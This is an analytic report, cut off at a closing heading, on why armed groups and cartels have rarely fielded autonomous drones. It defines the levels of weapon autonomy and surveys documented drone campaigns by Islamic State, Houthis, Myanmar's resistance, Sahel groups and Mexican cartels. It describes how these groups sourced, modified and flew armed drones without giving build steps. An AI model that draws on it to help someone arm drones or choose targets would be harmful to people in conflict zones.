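# Why small actors have rarely fielded autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons

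## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and who counts as a small actor?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon guides itself to a target that a person has selected. States have fielded both for decades. Small actors, meaning armed groups, criminal organisations, cells and individuals outside any state's forces, mostly have not, although they have taken up armed drones very quickly. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), a year-end review by ACLED, an organisation that logs political violence worldwide, lists 469 non-state armed groups that attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Yet the public record contains almost no confirmed cases in which such a group's drone found its own target. This is puzzling because the technology seems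 to be available. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that free AI software and light onboard processors already allowed people to turn camera drones into autonomous weapons.

ACLED's figure of 469 is a number of groups, so a militia that used one drone once counts as much as a force that launches them every week. The attacks are much more concentrated than the groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. ACLED's category also includes the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army, which is small only in the sense that it is not a state. Most importantly, ACLED's review has no information on how the groups controlled their drones. The conclusion that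 autonomous use is nearly absent is therefore a judgement from individual cases, and it depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon and who counts as a small actor.

### The Pentagon's definitions

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the discussion uses the American definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 policy with the same number. Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped "human" but defined an operator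 as a person, so the meaning is about the same.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch, so long as a person decides what to attack. The Congressional Research Service stresses that these categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. An advanced drone that needs a person's approval for each strike is semi-autonomous, while a fairly crude device that selects its own targets may be fully autonomous. Writers often use another set of labels for the same idea: a human "in the loop" selects the target, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop the attack, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. The Department of Defense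 treats the on-the-loop kind as a variety of autonomous weapon because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

The department gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group" and rules out a general class, such as a model of tank. A drone sent against a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to hit any tank it comes across is autonomous. The boundary is less clear in practice. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article by Noah Tan, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether drones that now hunt for single tanks are still attacking the group the commander chose.

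The two definitions also use different criteria. The autonomous one concerns what a weapon can do, while the semi-autonomous one concerns what its users intend, so some weapons fit both. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole attack alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one. A state's doctrine settles such cases, at least on paper. An insurgent group publishes no doctrine, so outsiders can classify its weapons only by how it has used them.

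The Department of Defense does not apply the directive to mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, cyber tools, unarmed platforms, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. These exclusions define the scope of the department's own approval process, so they do not show that a mine, for instance, lacks autonomy.

The Pentagon's definitions may change soon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 definitions remain the reference.

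### Four levels of control

Most of the weapons that small actors would plausibly make autonomous are drones. It helps to divide drones into finer levels of autonomy than the Pentagon does, based on what the operator does in the last minutes before impact.

A person steers a remotely piloted drone throughout its flight, watching through its camera. The typical example is an FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that its pilot usually crashes into the target. A fibre-optic drone has the same level of autonomy, since its pilot still steers it, but through a thin cable that prevents radio jamming. The cheap commercial multirotor drones that Horsey and colleagues describe among Myanmar's resistance groups are ordinarily remotely piloted too.

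A pre-programmed drone flies itself to fixed coordinates and cannot recognise what it hits. Russell compares such weapons to cruise missiles and cites a 13-drone attack on Russian bases in Syria. Such drones can hit an airfield or a fuel depot, but they will miss a vehicle that has driven away from the programmed coordinates.

Terminal guidance automates only the end of the flight. A person finds and marks the target, and onboard software then steers the weapon to it. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until its operator finds something to strike), operators flew most of the mission and gave up control at the final dive. The munition could keep pursuing the selected target after losing its data link. According to Just Security, Ukraine used a related arrangement in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside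 Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal. Onboard software also identified and prioritised targets, which puts the operation near the top of this level of autonomy.

Onboard target selection is the last level, and the only one that makes a drone autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. In February 2025 Russia deployed one such weapon, the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and which can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The idea is much older than current AI. From the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy could detect enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Radars are easy to pick out because they transmit. People and vehicles are much harder to distinguish from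 their surroundings, and even states have been slow to field weapons that can do so. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report that drones Ukrainian forces tested near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If confirmed, the journal says, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat.

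The same drone can operate at different levels of autonomy depending on which mode its user switches on, so the level describes an attack better than it describes a drone model. The number of drones launched is also a poor guide to autonomy. Journalists often call any mass launch a swarm, but in the strict sense the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another in flight, which a dozen drones flying separately to their own coordinates do not.

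Russell explains why the last level matters so much. A few home-made autonomous drones would pose much the same threat as a few piloted ones, though they would make assassination easier because they have no radio link to jam or trace. The large difference comes with scale. A small group has few pilots, so it can fly only a few piloted drones at once, but autonomy removes that limit.

### Mines and heat-seeking missiles

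Taken literally, the definitions cover some very old weapons. An armed pressure mine attacks without further action by an operator, as does a bomb that goes off when its victim opens a door. Insurgents have used both for generations. If these weapons count, there is no gap to explain, because small actors have been among the world's heaviest users of autonomous weapons.

Whether a mine selects its target is debatable. The Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of a target or specific group, and a pressure plate responds to weight without identifying anything. The person who chose the path did most of the selecting. A better reason to set mines aside is that they share none of the features that make autonomous drones hard to build or worrying at scale. A mine stays where someone put it and doesn't need to tell a truck from a tree. Mines are still useful evidence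 about motive. Groups that lay them plainly have no general objection to a weapon that kills when nobody is watching, so discomfort with giving up control is unlikely to explain why small actors have rarely fielded autonomous drones.

Shoulder-fired heat-seeking missiles are a harder case because they clearly meet the definition of semi-autonomous. The gunner picks an aircraft and fires, and the missile then homes in on the engine's heat. The Department of Defense expressly lists "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, traces autonomous homing weapons back to the Second World War and dates the combat debut of the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile to 1958. Insurgents have had portable heat-seeking missiles for decades, the best known being the Stingers that the United States gave to Afghan fighters in the 1980s.

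Small actors have used semi-autonomous weapons that states designed and factories built, and that arrived ready to fire. They have hardly ever made one or converted something else into one. This second fact bears more directly on AI, because the worry about AI misuse is mainly that software will let people produce capabilities that used to require a state. Small actors do build and modify drones. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study of Myanmar for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes armed groups that produce and weaponise drones from commercial components, using open-source knowledge that circulates through decentralised networks.

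Pre-programmed drones are semi-autonomous on a literal reading, since a person chooses the place and the machine flies there. But their software never senses the target, which is the step that recent AI has made easier, so it makes more sense to record them separately as a precedent. The gap in question then concerns weapons whose software senses a target and steers to it or chooses it, especially those that groups build or adapt themselves.

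### Kinds of small actor

The term "non-state actor" covers both the Rapid Support Forces and an aggrieved individual using personal funds. They differ in several ways that should affect whether they could develop an unfamiliar weapon. The comparison below is a rough generalisation with many exceptions.

| | Money | Territory | Time to prepare | Exposure to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents and militias | Taxes, smuggling, sometimes a foreign sponsor | Often hold ground | Years | Low in areas they hold, where the main danger is the army |
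| Cartels | Large criminal revenue | Partial control, often alongside the state | Years | Uneven; bribery and threats reduce it |
| Cells | Small, sometimes topped up by a parent organisation | None | Usually months | High |
| Lone attackers | Personal savings | None | Often weeks or months | High once they buy or talk, but no accomplice can inform on them |

Territory probably matters most for autonomy, because anyone who wants to rely on a drone that finds its own target has to fly it many times first and see what it gets wrong. A group that holds a valley can do that, but two people in a rented flat would have trouble doing it without being reported to the police. Small actors also differ in their aims. Horsey and colleagues contrast Myanmar's resistance groups with criminal groups in Latin America, which also use drones for surveillance around smuggling. A cartel wants to protect its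 business, which a spectacular new weapon may harm.

The categories of small actor overlap. In 2025 the US government designated six Mexico-based cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported, which changed their legal status but left their resources much the same. The Islamic State is an insurgent force in parts of Africa, where ACLED recorded about 79 percent of its activity in the first eleven months of 2025. Elsewhere it has sponsored cells or only inspired men who acted alone. The resources of whoever carried out an attack are a better guide than the name attached to it.

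### A claim that evidence could refute

Under these definitions, the claim is that, up to December 2026, small actors have almost never attacked with a weapon that they built or adapted themselves and whose onboard software either chose the target or sensed a target and steered to it.

"Almost never" needs a number attached, or no discovery could count against it. The claim would be wrong if investigators showed that 23 groups, about one in twenty of ACLED's 469, had attacked with such weapons, or that a single group had used them routinely over hundreds of strikes. Suitable evidence would include recovered drones with working target-recognition software, or court records from a prosecution. A group that bought a ready-made guidance unit and fitted it to its own drone would count, since that is adaptation. The claim could also fail for terminal guidance but hold for target selection. Terminal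 guidance needs much less capable software, so a change would most likely appear there first.

A state's use of autonomous drones would not count against the claim that small actors have rarely fielded autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Neither would a propaganda video of a prototype or the use of AI for other purposes. The terrorism analysts Broekaert and Clarke report that extremists have already used AI for propaganda, radicalisation by chatbot and operational planning, but they describe its role in weapons as a potential one. The most often cited strike, in Libya in 2020, is weak evidence against the claim because the manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously and accounts differ on whether its users were a government or a non-state force.

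The claim's one real weakness is that autonomy is hard to observe. Footage of a drone that a pilot steered into a truck can look identical to footage of one steered by software, and even wreckage may show only that the drone had an autonomous mode, not whether anyone had switched it on. Some autonomous attacks could therefore be among the thousands that observers have attributed to pilots. A group would be less likely to keep prolonged use hidden, because captured drones, defectors and the group's own boasting would all tend to reveal it.

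## How have insurgent and jihadist groups used drones?

Groups that already fly many ordinary drones are the small actors most likely to have tried autonomous ones, so their record is the best place to look for exceptions. It begins in 2006, when the Lebanese movement Hezbollah launched three armed drones at Israel and Israeli fighter jets shot them all down. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 armed drone attacks by violent non-state groups from 2006 to the end of 2023. The next attack on the list after 2006 was in 2014, so nearly all of them took place in the last ten years of that period.

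Haugstvedt gathered incidents from news alerts, terrorism databases and weekly searches, and included only those with verifiable details such as a date, a place and a target. The total is therefore a minimum, and coverage is uneven. It includes only 27 incidents in Myanmar, where ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by mid-2025. ACLED's later cut-off explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it. The total also includes only 257 Islamic State attacks across all years, although the group was carrying out dozens every month at its peak. This unevenness distorts the percentages too. Haugstvedt places 91.3 percent of attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, close to the share that Horsey and colleagues gave, but a fuller count for Myanmar alone would probably lower Haugstvedt's figure a good deal.

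The typical attack was small. Attackers used a single drone in 79 percent of cases, although Haugstvedt counted one drone unless a report indicated more, and two where a report mentioned drones in the plural without giving a number. Where casualty figures exist, the average attack killed 0.79 people. Two attacks that combined drones with missiles, one on a Yemeni army compound in 2020 and one on a Syrian military college in 2023, raised this average considerably, as they account for at least 200 of the 494 recorded deaths. About half of the attacks reached their target, and defenders stopped 37.3 percent. Haugstvedt breaks the attacks down by place, group, target and outcome but not by how the drones were steered, so that has to be established from evidence about each group.

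### Islamic State's "flying artillery"

Islamic State was the first group to use armed drones in large numbers, and it did so for less than a year. In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that by the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. Raymond Thomas, the American general in charge of special operations, described a 24-hour period early that year in which 70 drones flew, at one point with twelve directly overhead, and his forces had only small arms to fire at them.

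The group adapted commercial quadcopter drones to drop small munitions. A human operator had to fly each one over its target and release the bomb. Other operators used drones to watch the streets of Mosul and direct suicide drivers to their targets by radio or phone, or to correct the aim of mortars and rockets. *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes the bombing drones as "flying artillery". The term fits because they let a force without crewed aircraft strike from above at positions it could not easily reach from the ground.

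Islamic State developed its drones through purchasing and bureaucracy, and Speckhard and AbiNajm found no evidence that it relied on any government. Rassler traced its purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and found that two Bangladeshi brothers with firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain had moved money and equipment for it. A central committee for military manufacturing ran the drone programme and assigned it to a brigade, which standardised the munitions. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents from Mosul about how the group managed the programme and acquired what it needed.

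Rassler thinks planning for the Islamic State's drone campaign began at least a year before the campaign took off. The decline was faster, and in September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones. Iraqi forces had retaken Mosul that July, so the group lost workshops, launch sites and staff at about the time its opponents were improving their defences against small drones. The sighting figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

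Islamic State kept its drones simple partly by choice. Rassler argues that the group's planners knew the United States could outspend and out-engineer them, so they focused on cheap, replaceable devices. This is a reason to expect groups like Islamic State to adopt autonomy late, once autonomous devices are cheap and easy to replace.

### Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis

Haugstvedt attributes 53.9 percent of the attacks to groups with ties to Iran, including Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis in Yemen and several militias in Iraq.

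In 1992 Israel used a drone to guide the airstrike that killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas al-Musawi. By 1997 Hezbollah had reportedly learned to intercept unencrypted video from Israeli drones, which it used to ambush a commando unit, killing twelve Israeli soldiers. *On the Horizon* judges it highly likely that the group's own drone programme began shortly afterwards, and Iranian officials have openly said that they shared drone technology with it. In 2004 Hezbollah flew a drone, probably a variant of an Iranian model, over the Israeli town of Nahariya and back. One of the drones that Israel shot down in 2006 reportedly carried explosives and was meant to serve as a guided bomb. Iranian drones of this type can take commands from a ground station or follow a route set before take-off. It is uncertain which method Hezbollah used on a given flight, but neither involves software that recognises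 a target.

Hamas had Iranian help too but progressed more slowly. In 2005 Israeli intelligence broke up a cell that was trying to bring Hamas drone technology from the United Arab Emirates, and in 2012 Israel bombed sites where it suspected Hamas was developing armed drones. Hamas launched at least two drones during the 2014 war, one apparently modelled on an Iranian design, and Israel brought down both.

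Hamas's most effective drone attack used much simpler machines. On October 7, 2023, a first wave of small commercial drones struck observation towers, cameras and communications along the Gaza border, leaving Israeli forces partly blind while Hamas fighters broke through. Target recognition would have added very little, because human pilots flew the drones a short distance to fixed targets that the group had been able to study for years.

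The Houthis, who control much of north-western Yemen, carried out 431 drone attacks, the most of any group in Haugstvedt's data. They were responsible for 88.2 percent of the recorded attacks on civilian airports, most of those on energy infrastructure, and all of those on commercial ships. They also launched the two largest attacks in the data, sending 17 drones at a Saudi military base in June 2021 and 14 at ships in the Red Sea in December 2023. Defenders reportedly intercepted all of these drones.

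A pilot can't easily steer a small drone by radio over hundreds of kilometres, and the Houthis' long-range drones are generally pre-programmed to fly to coordinates that a person enters before launch, even when dozens fly at once. This is enough to attack fixed targets such as airports and refineries, but an attack on a moving ship needs a correction in flight from an operator or a sensor on the drone. It is much less clear how the Houthis have managed this, and their attacks on moving ships are where some onboard guidance is most plausible.

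*On the Horizon* argues that terrorist drone use changes in short bursts separated by long stable periods. It argues that most groups after 2018 were still using the methods that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had established by 2017, with the Houthis' long-range drones as the one notable exception. This looks right for many groups, but it fits Myanmar and northern Mali less well.

### Myanmar's resistance

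Armed drones were rare in Myanmar before the military seized power in February 2021. The resistance, made up of older ethnic armies and hundreds of groups formed after the coup, has no other aircraft. Its fighters reportedly first used an armed drone in December 2021. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by these groups at over 600 locations by the middle of 2025. The number of individual strikes is higher, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and codes a strike during active fighting as part of the battle.

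Myanmar's resistance groups began with commercial drones made for photography and farming, and later assembled their own from off-the-shelf parts. Some set up dedicated drone units, such as Federal Wings and Cloud Wings, which work with the Karen National Union, one of the older ethnic movements. Another group, Shar Htoo Waw, trains drone forces and shares technical knowledge. Drones played a large part in Operation 1027, an offensive in late 2023 in which an alliance of ethnic armies captured large areas of northern Shan state, and in 2024 resistance fighters took the town of Shadaw without a firefight. In November 2024, resistance fighters sent 24 drones against an air base and an infantry base at Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. They spent nearly a year planning the raid and lost a dozen drones, including those lost in trials.

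The army then caught up. It formed its own drone unit with Chinese and Russian training, copied some of the resistance's designs, and carried out more than 570 drone strikes by the time of ACLED's report. It also asked China to stop exporting parts to the resistance, and the price of a farm drone suitable for combat roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Most important for the question of control, the army installed jammers at almost all of its major bases. ACLED found that resistance groups lost drones, became more cautious with them and used them less. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers.

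Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so the fact that it hurt the resistance this badly is good evidence that people were flying most of its drones by radio. Some of the longer raids on fixed bases may have used pre-set coordinates. These groups needed terminal guidance against the jammers, and they had technical staff, several years of practice and a strong motive. Yet smaller groups responded by giving up on drones in defended places. ACLED reports that the better-equipped Kachin Independence Army could overcome the jamming, but does not say how. In July 2025, ACLED thought the military might gain a clear advantage that year.

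### The Sahel

Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, began using armed drones later, and their use is the most carefully documented. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), a study for the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, documents 245 drone incidents involving armed groups from the start of September 2023 to early July 2026. They took place in seven countries: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Togo. Strikes on fixed sites such as bases and militia camps made up 69 percent of them.

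Lyammouri and Milnes then marked certain attacks as milestones, meaning a group's first documented use of a type of drone, a type of munition or a tactic. They estimated how long each group had prepared for these attacks by adjusting training data from Ukraine for ten local conditions, including heat, dust and access to flight simulators. The incident record is based on observation, with the usual gaps in reporting from remote war zones. The preparation times are model estimates that depend on Malian rebels learning to fly drones in roughly the way Ukrainian soldiers do. The rest of the study simulates how different defences would perform.

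The two most relevant of the four groups in the data are JNIM (Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist movement in northern Mali. They are allies against the Malian army and its Russian backers, but their drone campaigns have developed very differently.

JNIM began its drone attacks in September 2023 by dropping two bombs on a militia in central Mali. Neither exploded, according to ACLED data in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026). The group extended its attacks to Burkina Faso in January 2024 and crashed a drone into a Togolese army post in April 2025, its first confirmed one-way strike. By June 2025 it was operating across several borders. Lyammouri and Milnes found that it then kept up its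 pace but showed no new capability for more than a year. It mostly dropped bombs, which suits a group with a limited stock because the drones can be reused.

The FLA's predecessor coalition first used drones in July 2024, ten months after JNIM, at the battle of Tinzaouaten near the Algerian border. In February 2025 the FLA attacked Tessalit airport with a larger surveillance drone that it had converted to carry weapons. Four months later it struck a Russian convoy with an FPV drone able to damage armoured vehicles, and Lyammouri and Milnes report that it had fibre-optic drones from July 2025. In September and October it attacked the control stations for Mali's Turkish-made military drones. The FLA was using FPV drones against armour within a year of its first strike, while JNIM took 19 months to get from its first strike to a confirmed one-way attack.

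The FLA did this with far fewer attacks than JNIM. By mid-November 2026, the FLA and its predecessors had carried out 48 drone attacks, compared with JNIM's 187, according to ACLED figures published by Corey-Boulet and colleagues.

Analysts told Reuters in the same investigation that JNIM increased its one-way strikes during 2026, which qualifies the claim that the group has stopped advancing. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reported that JNIM hit an army drone base at Sévaré with one-way drones in September. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) described an ambush near Niono later that month that began with drones, followed by a ground assault, and killed at least four Russians. These attacks suggest that JNIM is still improving how it uses the techniques it has. They do not refute Lyammouri and Milnes, who were writing about new techniques, because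 JNIM had known how to make one-way strikes since 2025.

People steered these drones. The FLA's own footage shows operators adjusting their lock on a target after a first hit and striking it again as it moves for cover. "Lock" can also refer to onboard software that holds a target in view, which would be a form of terminal guidance. But Lyammouri and Milnes present the footage as evidence of the operators' skill, which implies that the pilots aimed the drones themselves. If investigators recovered a drone with tracking software from one of these attacks, the FLA would be a serious candidate for the first exception to the claim.

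Outside training may partly explain the FLA's rapid progress. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians gave the separatists a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, about ten months before the battle of Tinzaouaten. Reuters could not determine which Ukrainians were involved, and Ukraine's foreign ministry has rejected accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel. Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) reported that some FLA personnel, including a former commander, had moved to JNIM and appeared to have contributed to its technical progress. Reuters could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from the Ukrainian course.

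Two regional branches of Islamic State also fly drones, though less often. ACLED has counted 15 drone attacks by the West African branch since 2024. The Sahel branch attacked the main military airfield in Niamey, the capital of Niger, with motorcycles, mortars and drones in January 2026, but sources disagree about whether the drones dropped weapons or only watched and guided fire. UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills in the region. In *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), an article in US Africa Command's magazine ADF, however, Rassler calls African extremists' innovation "mostly homegrown" and points to online footage from Ukraine as their main source. Both accounts could be true, since 13 trainers spread over several countries may not have changed much.

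### The attack at Gao

On March 11, 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against Camp Firhoun, a base at Gao airport in Mali. A short-range air defence system operated by Russian forces reportedly shot down 12 drones, most of the first wave. It failed to stop the second wave, which carried weapons that scatter fragments. The damage still seems to have been slight. Satellite images from the next day show no major damage, and the Malian army also said there was none on that scale. Gao is the only one of the 245 cases where an active counter-drone system was credited with engaging the attackers.

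Lyammouri and Milnes call the Gao launch the first claimed non-state drone swarm in the region, but they explain in a note that they use "swarm" for any large coordinated launch. It also qualifies under the US Government Accountability Office's definition, which counts drones centrally controlled from a ground station as the lowest tier of swarm. It does not meet the definitions used by the US Department of Homeland Security and NATO, which require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate with one another in flight.

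Eighteen pilots flew the 25 drones, according to the journalist Wassim Nasr. If the waves were of similar size, each pilot would have flown only one drone at a time. The attack required many trained people in the same place, a requirement that Russell expects autonomy to remove, but it did not require drones that could coordinate or find their own targets.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took roughly 8,600 hours of training, about 180 practice drones, and a wider team of some 54 people supporting the pilots. Preparation may have begun as early as July 2024, when the FLA's predecessor was carrying out its first drone strikes. These figures come from the Ukrainian training data, so they indicate the scale of the effort better than they describe what the FLA did. If they are even roughly right, a drone that needed no pilot would have been very useful to the group.

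The FLA has not repeated the attack at that scale, according to published reports. When it and JNIM jointly attacked several Malian cities in late April 2026, the footage the FLA released from Kidal showed only four drone strikes. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute this limited use to shortages of operators and equipment and to unreliable drones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Developments in the Sahel* reports that a suicide car bomb killed Mali's defence minister in the same offensive.

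### What the strongest drone units have in common

These groups differ in ideology, wealth and enemies, and they have got their drones and their help in quite different ways.

| Group | Who or what steered the drones | Where the drones came from | Help from a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | Operators | Commercial purchases in several countries | None known |
| Hezbollah | Operators or pre-set routes | Iranian designs | Iran |
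| Hamas | Operators on October 7, 2023 | Iranian-style designs and commercial models | Iran |
| Houthis | Mostly pre-set coordinates; unclear for attacks on ships | Mainly designs with Iranian links | Iran |
| Myanmar's resistance | Mostly operators, by radio | Commercial models and home assembly | No direct military aid |
| JNIM | Operators | Commercial models, smuggled in | None known |
| FLA | Operators | Commercial models, smuggled in | Ukrainian training, by the FLA's account |

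All of these groups have had territory, or at least remote country that the state did not control. *On the Horizon* attributes Islamic State's success partly to the largely uncontested ground in Syria and Iraq, where the group could experiment with little opposition. A group with a base to return to can tolerate losing a dozen drones over a year of preparation, as happened before the Meiktila raid.

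Most of these groups also have permanent drone staff. Islamic State had a drone brigade, the Karen forces have Federal Wings and Cloud Wings, and the FLA is the only group in the Sahel that publicly acknowledges a dedicated drone unit. JNIM attacks often with drones but has no publicly known drone unit. But most of the complicated operations, with many drones in the air or a drone strike timed to a ground assault, have come from groups that kept specialists together for months.

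Insurgent and jihadist groups without a sponsor depend on commercial drones made elsewhere, so they suffer quickly when a border closes or prices double, as happened in Myanmar. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a lack of drones, more than a lack of ability, probably keeps Sahelian groups from carrying out more damaging attacks.

A state sponsor is less necessary than the other three. Islamic State built the most active programme of its time without one, and Myanmar's resistance has carried out more recorded strikes than the Houthis had in Haugstvedt's data. Sponsors seem to extend a group's range and speed up its learning. Most groups that can strike targets hundreds of kilometres away have had Iranian help, and a month of foreign training may have saved the FLA a year or more of trial and error.

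This comparison is weak because it begins with groups that succeeded. Others had similar advantages and did much less with them. Al-Shabaab has held large parts of rural Somalia for years and raises substantial taxes there, yet *On the Horizon* describes it as using drones to monitor security forces and pick out targets. Territory and money may be necessary for a strong drone unit, but they don't guarantee one.

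The groups in the table had room to test, experienced staff and a supply of aircraft, and three of them could get help from a state's engineers. They still relied on pilots or fixed coordinates, except possibly in Houthi attacks on ships. A lack of resources may explain why a cell in a rented flat has no autonomous drone, but it is a much weaker explanation for Hezbollah or the FLA.

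## How have cartels and armed groups in Latin America used drones?

Mexican cartels still seem to use human pilots for their drones, as they did when smuggling flights began around 2010. They have more money than most insurgencies and can hire former soldiers and technicians, so they would be among the groups most likely to have autonomous weapons if money and recruits were enough.

### From smuggling to bombing in Mexico

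Cartels began by modifying commercial drones to carry small loads of drugs, according to *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. In April 2015, American border agents made the first drug seizure involving a drone when they stopped two men in California with about 13 kilograms of heroin that a drone had carried from Mexico over several trips. *Looming & Lethal* (Damiani, 2024) notes that nobody found the drone or its pilot. Four years later, a border agent near El Paso watched a drone cross the border several times. About two minutes after its last trip, ten people tried to cross at the same spot. The Border Patrol called this the first known use of a drone as a lookout for such a crossing.

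Cartels still use drones along the US-Mexico border mainly for surveillance. *Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems by FTO-Designated Mexico-Based Cartels* (2025), an assessment by the US National Counterterrorism Center and other agencies, estimates that cartels were making hundreds of drone flights a day there by early 2025, mostly to watch the authorities. The agencies knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States and expected cartels to avoid one because it would bring unwanted attention.

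Armed drones appeared in Mexico in 2017, but for several years the only evidence was police seizures and threats against officials. In April 2021 a cartel drone wounded two police officers in Michoacán, the first such injuries that Damiani records. The army admitted in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers. In most attacks a pilot hovered a small commercial drone over the target and dropped an explosive.

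FPV drones appeared in 2025. *Cartel Members Fought In Ukraine To Learn FPV Drone Skills* (Altman, 2025) reports that someone found a fairly intact one in the western state of Nayarit around March. An analyst who tracks the cartels attributed it to a failed attack by the Jalisco New Generation Cartel on a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel. That October, a drone attack hit a state prosecutor's office in Baja California. KEDT (2026), an American public broadcaster, reported three drones, while Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* mentions one and attributes the attack to the Jalisco cartel.

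The most careful count of drone attacks attributed to Mexican cartels comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Its report, *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026), lists 221 incidents. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, 27 of them were fatal and 77 people died, so about seven in eight caused no recorded death. The researchers linked 42 incidents to the Jalisco cartel and about 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana, another cartel. The attackers in 136 cases, more than 60 percent, remain unidentified.

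The true number of attacks is probably much higher. The Mexican army counted 260 drone bombings in 2023 alone, according to a second-hand report, Alabama Gazette's *Mexican Drug Cartels Weaponize Drones in Escalating Conflict* (2025). Mexican authorities also seized 2,889 drone munitions in a single operation in Sinaloa in April 2025, according to Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*. A stockpile of that size suggests far more than 221 incidents, even if each used several munitions.

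### The Jalisco cartel's drone operators

The Jalisco cartel has the best-documented drone unit in the region. NCTC describes a trained group of operators and thinks the cartel probably began arming drones in about 2021. Police raids have uncovered workshops where the cartel modified its drones, according to a seminar by NCITE researchers in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026). Florida International University's *Ilicit Actors Use of Drones and Technology* reports that the Sinaloa Cartel has a specialised unit too.

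These specialists have helped the Jalisco cartel move from dropping explosives to FPV attacks and trials of fibre-optic control. Dropping explosives and FPV attacks both still depend on a pilot, but FPV flying takes more skill. An observer of the cartels told Altman that it is closer to flying a real aircraft than an ordinary camera drone. Few people seem to have these skills. Ziemer (2025), in *The Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America*, argues that a small share of each group's members hold most of the expertise, so governments could do disproportionate damage by going after them.

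One published claim connects the cartel's drones to AI. Mexico Daily Post's *CJNG and Sinaloa Cartel incorporate AI for digital crimes and logistics* (2025) cites a study by PACCTO 2.0, a European-funded programme against organised crime, which describes the Jalisco drone unit as combining AI for surveillance with improvised weapons. This description is too vague to establish what the software does, but taken at face value, it refers to AI used for surveillance rather than for aiming weapons.

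### Did cartel members train in Ukraine?

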